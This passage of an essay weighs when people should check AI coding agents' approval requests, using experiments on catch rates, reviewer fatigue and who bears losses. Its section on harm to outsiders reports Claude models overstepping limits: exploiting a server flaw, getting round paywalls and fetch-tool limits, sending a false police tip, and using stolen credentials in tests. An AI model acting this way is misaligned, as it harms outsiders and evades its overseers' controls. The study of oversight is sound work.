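| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the automatic reviewer missed. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused only 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

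Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's block rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands weren't harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous command. If it appeared after a fixed time, testers who approved requests quickly would have seen more of them by then, so the group with 50 or more requests would have included more people who were careless from the start.

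Each person saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether the same people miss every danger or everyone misses most of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary requests, so a few of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger.

Anthropic paid for the experiment and sells auto mode, the product that did better in it. Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic told him, before the company published the results, that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. Scoring an approval or a refusal leaves little room for bias, but the choice of commands and setting could affect the results a lot. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was.

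### Whether the testers were right to approve

The testers had no files of their own to lose. If they assumed that nothing in the test environment mattered, L was zero, and reading was not worth even a second, whatever the values of q and d. Approving everything was then the sensible way to finish the job.

The testers had some reason to be careful, since they knew someone was evaluating them and a professional tester may worry about looking careless. But they didn't know the evaluation concerned approvals, so they may have put their effort into the coding instead.

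There is some evidence that people check more when more is at stake, though it comes from their own accounts of what they do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they adjusted their checking to the importance of the task, the time available and their confidence in the system. One said they wouldn't use AI output directly for high-priority work. Another knew they were checking too little and blamed a lack of discipline rather than a lack of awareness.

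In the Bonn experiment with signed messages, offering people a bonus that they would lose if they accepted an unsafe message lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. The same improvement would have raised the testers' refusals to about 27%, still far below the reviewer's 89%. This comparison is only a rough guide because the tasks were so different, and a threat to someone's own work might have a much larger effect than a 50-cent bonus.

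Many testers may therefore have been rational to refuse so rarely, but the experiment can't show that they reasoned this way. A stronger version would give half the testers a bonus that they lost if they approved a harmful command, and record how long each request stayed on the screen. If the bonus made testers read the requests and refuse the harmful ones, the 13.6% would mostly reflect a choice not to look. If they read for longer and still approved harmful commands, that would suggest they lacked either information or the knowledge to use it.

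### Requests nobody reads and requests nobody can judge

Both problems appear in the 290 public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 point out a weakness. The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

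Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, so at least six reports had both problems.

The researchers attribute automatic approval to fatigue, since a session can produce hundreds of requests. One of their examples of an uninformative request is `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show the code that will run.

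Long requests can be just as unhelpful. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex requested approval for a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user had to work out from the code that the script would change just one word. Codex also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, without explaining how much that would allow.

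The counts don't show which problem is more common in everyday use, because people mostly report accidents that are serious or strange. Neither group covers a user who saw a clear request and approved it without reading, the case Anthropic's experiment tried to reproduce. People may be reluctant to report doing this.

The right remedy depends on why the person misses the danger. Someone who isn't reading may benefit from fewer harmless requests, a more noticeable interruption or an automatic reviewer, but a longer explanation won't help. Someone who reads carefully but can't tell what a command will do needs to see its effects. The file-damage researchers built a file system that records which files each command changes and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents used those records to notice and undo the damage in eight. In the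 other three, the changes stayed on hold, but a user would still have had to spot the damage.

Uninformative requests can also cause inattention. If reading such requests can't reveal the danger, a sensible person stops reading them, and may then stop reading similar requests that do contain the necessary facts.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings that interrupt people but leave the checking to them. They gave 303 people tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Some saw one notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside every answer, and some got an alert that stopped their work when the agent's output was suspicious. Of those who saw only the notice, 8.6% later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something wrong, compared with 20% of those who saw the reminders and 25% of those who got the alerts.

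The alerts helped much more on some tasks than on others:

| Task | Noticed a problem with the notice | Noticed a problem with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can quickly see that a letter is wrong, but comparing travel options or checking whether an email is genuine takes longer. This fits the idea that an interruption helps when people aren't paying attention, but not when they lack information.

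The exact percentages may be unreliable. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results table lists 183, 60 and 60. People who had just dismissed an alert also had an obvious reason to say something was unusual, even if they had found nothing themselves.

### Catch rates in other experiments

Several other experiments measured how often people stop a known problem. The table below includes the 34 people in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse every action, and two of the four kinds of request that Hossain and colleagues tested. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests didn't detect.

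| Study | What people checked | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Everyday actions, described in plain words | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short descriptions of actions | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests that explained the consequence | Half of requests | 75.8% |
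| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a hidden defect | 2 of 6 tasks | 39.4% |
| Li and colleagues, notice only | Work by a manipulated agent | Every task | 8.6% |

People did best where judging requests was their only job, while in the other experiments they also had work to finish. Participants in Yan's simulation stopped more than half of the unwanted actions, even though they also had nothing of their own to lose. A lack of stakes therefore can't fully explain the 13.6%.

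Yan's participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each action, which costs 4.4 cents at $20 an hour. If people catch 59.6% of dangerous requests and each one they miss loses $500, checking prevents enough losses to cover that cost when at least 1 request in 6,800 is dangerous. The descriptions included the data, recipient or amount of money involved, which made the actions far easier to judge than a shell script.

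Some of the actions that Yan counts as misses may not have been mistakes. The agent wasn't supposed to call the airport to confirm a flight, but 30 of the 34 people allowed it, perhaps because they thought it useful. Participants blocked about 68% of the other unwanted actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Missing information explains part of the difference between Hossain and colleagues' two rows. People who saw the short description answered 57% of questions about the situation correctly, while those who saw the consequence answered 82% correctly. But the fuller request raised workload ratings from 27 to 43 out of 100. The study was too short to show whether people would keep reading requests like this all day.

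Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra five minutes cost about $1.67, 30 times as much as a ten-second check. If that time were enough to find any such defect, and a missed defect would cost $500, the extra work would be worthwhile when at least 1 task in 300 contained one. Finding the defect probably took less than the full five minutes, because participants also spent some of that time repairing the code.

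People were poor judges of whether they had checked enough. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Between the two rounds, they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, and the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Skill seems to matter too, since the six beginners resolved 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups are small.

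Supervision sometimes works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents that operate websites, on pages designed to push visitors into choices they might not want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they ended the task when it did something unexpected. Ending the task raises d, but it also raises c, because the person loses the work whenever the agent was right. People supervising an agent also paid less attention to parts of the page outside the agent's path.

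People probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in ordinary work than in experiments where such requests are common. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling data. In one of its experiments, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Dangerous commands may be thousands of times rarer than those targets.

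The benefit of checking can therefore fall faster than the danger does. If q falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and d falls from 60% to 30% as a result, each check prevents one-twentieth as much harm as before, rather than the one-tenth expected from the fall in q alone.

Asking several people and following the majority doesn't solve this problem when each misses more than half of the dangers. Suppose three people each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, independently of one another. A majority would refuse only about 5%. If any one of them could stop a command, they would stop just over a third of the dangerous ones, but take three times as much time and refuse more harmless commands.

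### A reviewer who tires

If each request makes people worse at judging the next one, asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. A program called a guard scores each action for risk. It allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a person, whose reliability depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

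reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests reviewed − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the person catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding actions. At a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through, 42%, when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the person. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because a person who is sent too many actions gets tired and approves dangerous ones. Sending too few also lets dangerous actions through, because the guard allows them itself.

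Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in human reviewers, and chose the formula's starting point, rate of decline and lower limit. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real people. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later on, but they refused about 17% at the start, whereas a fresh reviewer in Turan's model never makes a mistake.

The result also depends on whether the guard can tell risky actions from safe ones. If it chose at random, sending everything to the person would be safest in this model, because even a tired person catches 20% of the dangers, while no one would catch the dangers the guard allowed. Keeping requests from the person helps only if they are mostly harmless and would have tired the person before a dangerous one arrived.

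The percentages don't apply to normal work, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and classed two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. Those labels are one person's judgement. When language models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records from real projects to track how 400 people's behaviour changed over months. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, and the study covered 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined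 over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce both changes, since reviewers would have less to criticise, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it.

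Planting known faults in some pull requests would show whether reviewers were catching a smaller share of faults, but not whether they had become careless. A reviewer who reads less closely because the agent has become more reliable will also miss more of the faults that remain.

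## How large the loss is and who bears it

Even someone who would spot every danger has little reason to look if other people bear the losses from mistakes. Whenever they do, L in the decision rule q × d × L > c is smaller for the person deciding than for everyone combined.

### When the bank refunds the money

Herley argues that American bank customers stand to lose very little money to online fraud. A federal rule called Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, though not cheques or credit cards. It limits the customer's liability to $50 if they report the loss within two days of discovering it. The limit protects even careless customers, such as those who write their PIN on their debit card.

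Some companies promised more than that. Wells Fargo guaranteed to cover 100% of any money that an unauthorised person removed through its online services, and the investment company Fidelity made a similar promise. Bank of Ireland at first refused to refund the victims of a 2006 attack, but later paid them in full.

If the bank refunds everything, a phishing victim loses only the time it takes to sort out the fraud. On Herley's figures, that loss averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, or 3.6 minutes if the stolen money counts as well. A minute a day spent reading web addresses is far too much by either figure.

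Who bears the loss does matter for a precaution that takes little time, such as the quick address check, which takes about three and a half minutes a year. If the check always worked, the losses it prevented for customers and banks together would be worth about as much as the time spent on it, but a customer who expects a refund would spend more time checking than the check saved.

Herley's case against constant vigilance therefore doesn't depend on banks refunding customers, but his further claim, that customers gain nothing financially by avoiding phishing, would fail if the refunds stopped.

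Refunds shift the loss to the bank, which presumably recovers some of it through fees and interest rates, so careful customers help pay for careless ones. Bearing the loss also gives the bank a reason to prevent fraud, and it can watch millions of accounts for unusual transfers, which no customer can do.

### Careless users who harm strangers

A common reply to Herley is that careless people put others at risk. Criminals can use an infected computer to send spam or attack websites while its owner notices, at most, that it is slow. The owner's loss, L, is then close to zero, and strangers bear nearly all the harm.

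How much caution this justifies depends on the amount of harm. The spam campaign in Herley's paper wasted about $28,000 worth of other people's time. If 10,000 infected computers sent it, each wasted about $2.80 worth. At one such campaign a week, a computer would waste about $147 worth of other people's time a year. If 1 careless owner in 20 has an infected computer, the expected harm per careless owner is about $7.30 a year, or half an hour's time at $14.50 an hour.

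If those invented but not absurd numbers are right, people should let their computers install updates automatically, which takes almost no effort, but shouldn't spend a minute a day on precautions, which adds up to six hours a year. The reply is therefore a good argument for precautions that take little effort and protect other people. The advice about reading web addresses would be justified only if phishing did about 100 times as much harm to outsiders as it does to victims and banks.

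### How much an agent can destroy

An agent can cause anything from a minute's inconvenience to the loss of years of work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 207 confirmed accidents and demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the victims could recover easily, 29% needed a lot of work to recover, and 40% permanently lost some or all of what the agent had damaged. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords.

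Ordinary accidents are much milder. In Tang and colleagues' broader sample, only 11 of 1,372 episodes of damage were hard to reverse.

Rare disasters can make up most of the total loss. Suppose ordinary damage costs $20 to repair and damage that is hard to reverse costs $20,000. The 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage would then account for 89% of the losses in the sample. The average loss would be about $180, nine times what a developer who had seen only ordinary accidents would expect.

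One of the reported accidents involved Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user switched off its deletion protection, which let the agent delete anything without approval. The user wanted it to clear away duplicate files, but it later deleted 90% of the project. The user probably avoided many tedious requests about duplicates, but also gave up the chance to refuse the deletions that mattered.

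An approval request might not have prevented another of the accidents. An agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line normally interprets as the user's home folder. The agent left out the punctuation that would have marked "~" as a plain file name, so it deleted the home folder instead. To catch the mistake, someone reading the command would have had to know what "~" normally means and notice the missing punctuation.

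### Who pays for an approved action

An agent has no money of its own, and nobody can hold it responsible under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. The loss therefore has to fall on a person or an organisation.

People who use an agent privately will often bear the loss themselves. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to roughly what the customer has recently paid them. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays $240 a year, so under a $240 limit they would bear more than 99% of a $100,000 loss.

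Agent makers also ask users to do much of the work of preventing harm. Anthropic advises people who let Claude operate their browser to review its proposed actions before approving them, especially on new websites. It also recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This advice doesn't settle who bears a loss. The separate profile is more dependable than reviewing actions, because it lowers L even when the user isn't paying attention.

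At work, the employer usually bears the loss from an employee's honest mistake. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the user had been approving actions by hand and had approved this one, Anthropic and anyone whose information was in the report would have borne most of the harm. The employee might have spent an afternoon dealing with the mistake, or conceivably been fired.

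### When an agent spends money

Banks spent the autumn of 2026 trying to avoid paying for agents' mistakes. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large American banks were finding agents using customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent their login details. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for what the agent was doing, or even whether the agent had permission to use the account.

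Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and several other banks restricted them. Most banks now allow agents to view an account without moving money, or plan to. (Mills relied on unnamed sources for much of this, and Morgan Stanley said that it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.)

The banks also rewrote their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Citi made customers responsible for anything an outside AI tool does with their account, including what a thief does after hacking the tool. PNC and Citizens adopted similar positions the same week, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had done so in October. The banks say they won't reverse an agent's transactions, even mistaken ones. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on the extra liability.

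Wells Fargo, whose guarantee Herley quoted in 2009, then told customers that they are responsible for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). This doesn't strictly conflict with the guarantee, which covered withdrawals by someone the customer hadn't authorised, because a customer who gives an agent a password has given that agent some authorisation.

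The legal question is how much the customer authorised. An American bank can't use its terms to remove Regulation E's protection, which covers only unauthorised transfers. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for less than $100 and it spends $180. The customer gave the agent access to the account but didn't agree to that purchase.

Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". Lawyers expect such cases to end up in court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether the banks are treating customers unfairly, but gives no outcome yet.

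PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion at a banking conference in November. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told the agent to buy, and credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing the purchase. An enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI companies should bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions.

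That proposal has merit because the company can correct a fault for all its users at once, while each user can only watch for it. But it is hard to prove what the instructions were. If a user asks for "a decent coat", people could easily disagree about whether a $600 coat was a mistake. Users who know that the company will pay also have less reason to give clear instructions or read requests.

The banks' terms have the opposite effect. If an agent makes a wrong payment of $1,000, a customer who bears the whole loss loses 20 times as much as one whose liability is capped at $50. For the customer who bears it all, reading each payment request is worthwhile even if wrong payments are 20 times rarer. But reading requests doesn't help if a thief hacks the agent and moves the money without asking. The customer can reduce that risk only by choosing the agent carefully or keeping it out of the account.

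### Harm to outsiders

Some of the people an agent harms have no contract with its user or its maker, and nobody asks for their approval. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, gives examples from the company's own tests and everyday work. The affected websites included some run by federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Claude did four kinds of things that it should not have done:

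- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The sender of a false tip loses nothing, but the tip can waste a detective's time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

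Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It informed the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Since the cases came from the company's own tests and work, they don't show how often Claude harms outsiders when customers use it.

Relying on the user's approval has a weakness when an action harms outsiders. If an agent evades a $30 fee, the user saves $30 and the website loses it. A selfish user who understood the request might still approve it. The catch rate for such actions therefore depends on whether the user recognises the harm and whether they want to stop it.

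In July, Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents, which also occurred during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that a software package from one test was online for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude obtained and used. In another test, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise.

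None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Victims who don't know about an intrusion can't demand compensation, so the law gives an agent's user or maker less reason to be careful than the harm warrants.

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents deal with each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent misunderstand each other, both users may approve a step that looks sensible and still get an order neither wanted.

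### One calculation with every term

The following example illustrates how the four quantities combine for a coding agent, and doesn't estimate anyone's actual risk. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, a five-second glance at an approval request costs 8.3 cents. The refusal rates of Anthropic's testers, 13.6% overall and about 5% late in a session, serve as rough catch rates.

If a dangerous action would cost $1,000, the break-even share is

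$0.083 / (0.136 × $1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,630

A glance is then worth the time if at least 1 request in 1,630 is dangerous. Changing one quantity at a time gives very different answers:

| Five-second glance | Catch rate | Loss that counts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 13.6% | $1,000 | 1 in 1,630 |
| Late in a long session | 5% | $1,000 | 1 in 600 |
| An action that could do far more damage | 13.6% | $100,000 | 1 in 163,000 |
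| The user bears a tenth of the basic loss | 13.6% | $100 | 1 in 163 |

The developer could instead study the request for a minute, which costs $1. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 80%. Someone who would otherwise glance should compare the extra cost with the extra protection:

($1 − $0.083) / ((0.80 − 0.136) × $1,000) ≈ 1 in 720

For a $1,000 loss, the developer should therefore approve requests without looking if fewer than 1 in 1,630 is dangerous, glance at each one if the share is between 1 in 1,630 and 1 in 720, and study each one if the share is higher.

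If studying a request for a full minute still catches 80% of dangers late in a long session, glancing is never the best choice. A glance that catches only 5% is worth the time when more than 1 in 600 requests is dangerous, while studying is worth it above 1 in 800. A tired developer is therefore better off either studying the request or not reading it at all.

The 80% is the least certain number here. In the invoice experiment, people caught about 76% of harmful actions when the request explained the consequences, but only 45% when it gave a short description. Studying a bare command such as `npm test` for a minute may catch nothing. If a minute's study caught only 30% of harmful actions, it would be better than a glance only if more than about 1 in 180 requests were harmful.

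### Skimming some requests and studying others

The same person can sensibly treat two requests very differently. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests. Ninety-nine are routine, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that would cost $1,000. The other is an irreversible change to a production database, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would cost $100,000. The expected loss is one cent for each routine request and $100 for the database change.

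| What the developer does | Cost of time | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Glances at everything | $8.33 | $13.73 | $5.40 |
| Studies everything | $100.00 | $80.79 | −$19.21 |
| Glances at the routine requests and studies the database change | $9.25 | $80.13 | $70.88 |

Studying every request prevents the most harm but is still worse overall than approving every request blindly. The best of the four strategies prevents almost as much harm and takes less than ten minutes.

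The 99 glances at routine requests cost $8.25 and directly prevent only 13 cents' worth of harm. They are worthwhile because the developer needs them to find the request that deserves a full minute. If the agent asked only about the database change, or marked it clearly, the developer could skip the glances and gain $79.

The developer in the last row spends less than six seconds per request on average and approves nearly all requests, much as a careless developer would.

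Studying the database change can still be worth the time when there is an automatic reviewer. If the reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous changes, about 1 in 9,000 of the changes it lets through is dangerous. If the developer catches 80% of the dangerous changes that the reviewer misses, a minute's study prevents an expected loss of $8.80 and costs $1 of time. This fits Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. But the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed. At that rate, a minute's study would prevent an expected loss of 55 cents, which is less than it costs.

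### When the person approving doesn't bear the loss

Suppose approving a dangerous request causes a $1,000 loss, of which the user bears $100. If between 1 in 1,630 and 1 in 163 requests is dangerous, the user does better by approving without looking, but other people lose more than the user saves.

If the loss is large enough, even a small share of it can make someone careful. A developer who bears a tenth of the $100,000 loss from the database change saves an expected $8 by spending a minute, or $1 of time, studying the change. One who bears only a hundredth would save an expected 80 cents for the same $1, so that developer does better to glance at it, which costs 8.3 cents and saves 13.6. The net benefit to everyone then drops from $79 to about $13.50.

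A person's break-even share depends on how much of the loss they bear relative to how much of the reading time they bear. If an employer covers 90% of both, c and L shrink in proportion for the employee, so the employee's break-even share is the same as the employer's. The two shares differ when the employer covers the losses but judges staff only by how much work they finish, because every minute of reading then counts against the employee.

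One remedy is to make the person who approves an action pay more of the loss, as the banks have done. If a customer bears only $50 of a mistake, glancing at each $1,000 payment breaks even when 1 payment in 82 is wrong. If the customer bears the whole loss, it breaks even at 1 in 1,630. Bearing more of the loss brings the customer's interest closer to everyone's, but it can't help them recognise a danger that the request doesn't show. If d is zero, a larger L only makes the user poorer when something goes wrong.

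Another option is to give the decision to whoever bears the loss. A company can require the team that owns a database to approve changes to it, no matter which employee started the agent. That team has more to lose and probably knows more about what a change will do, so both L and d go up. This works less well when the loss falls on outsiders such as the police department, because nobody can realistically consult them about every form an agent fills in.

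Making the agent's developer liable could lead to fewer dangerous actions and clearer requests. But if clicking "approve" transfers the loss to the user, the developer has a reason to ask too often, just as other companies have a reason to show too many warnings. Counting approval as consent only when the request showed the danger would remove much of that incentive.
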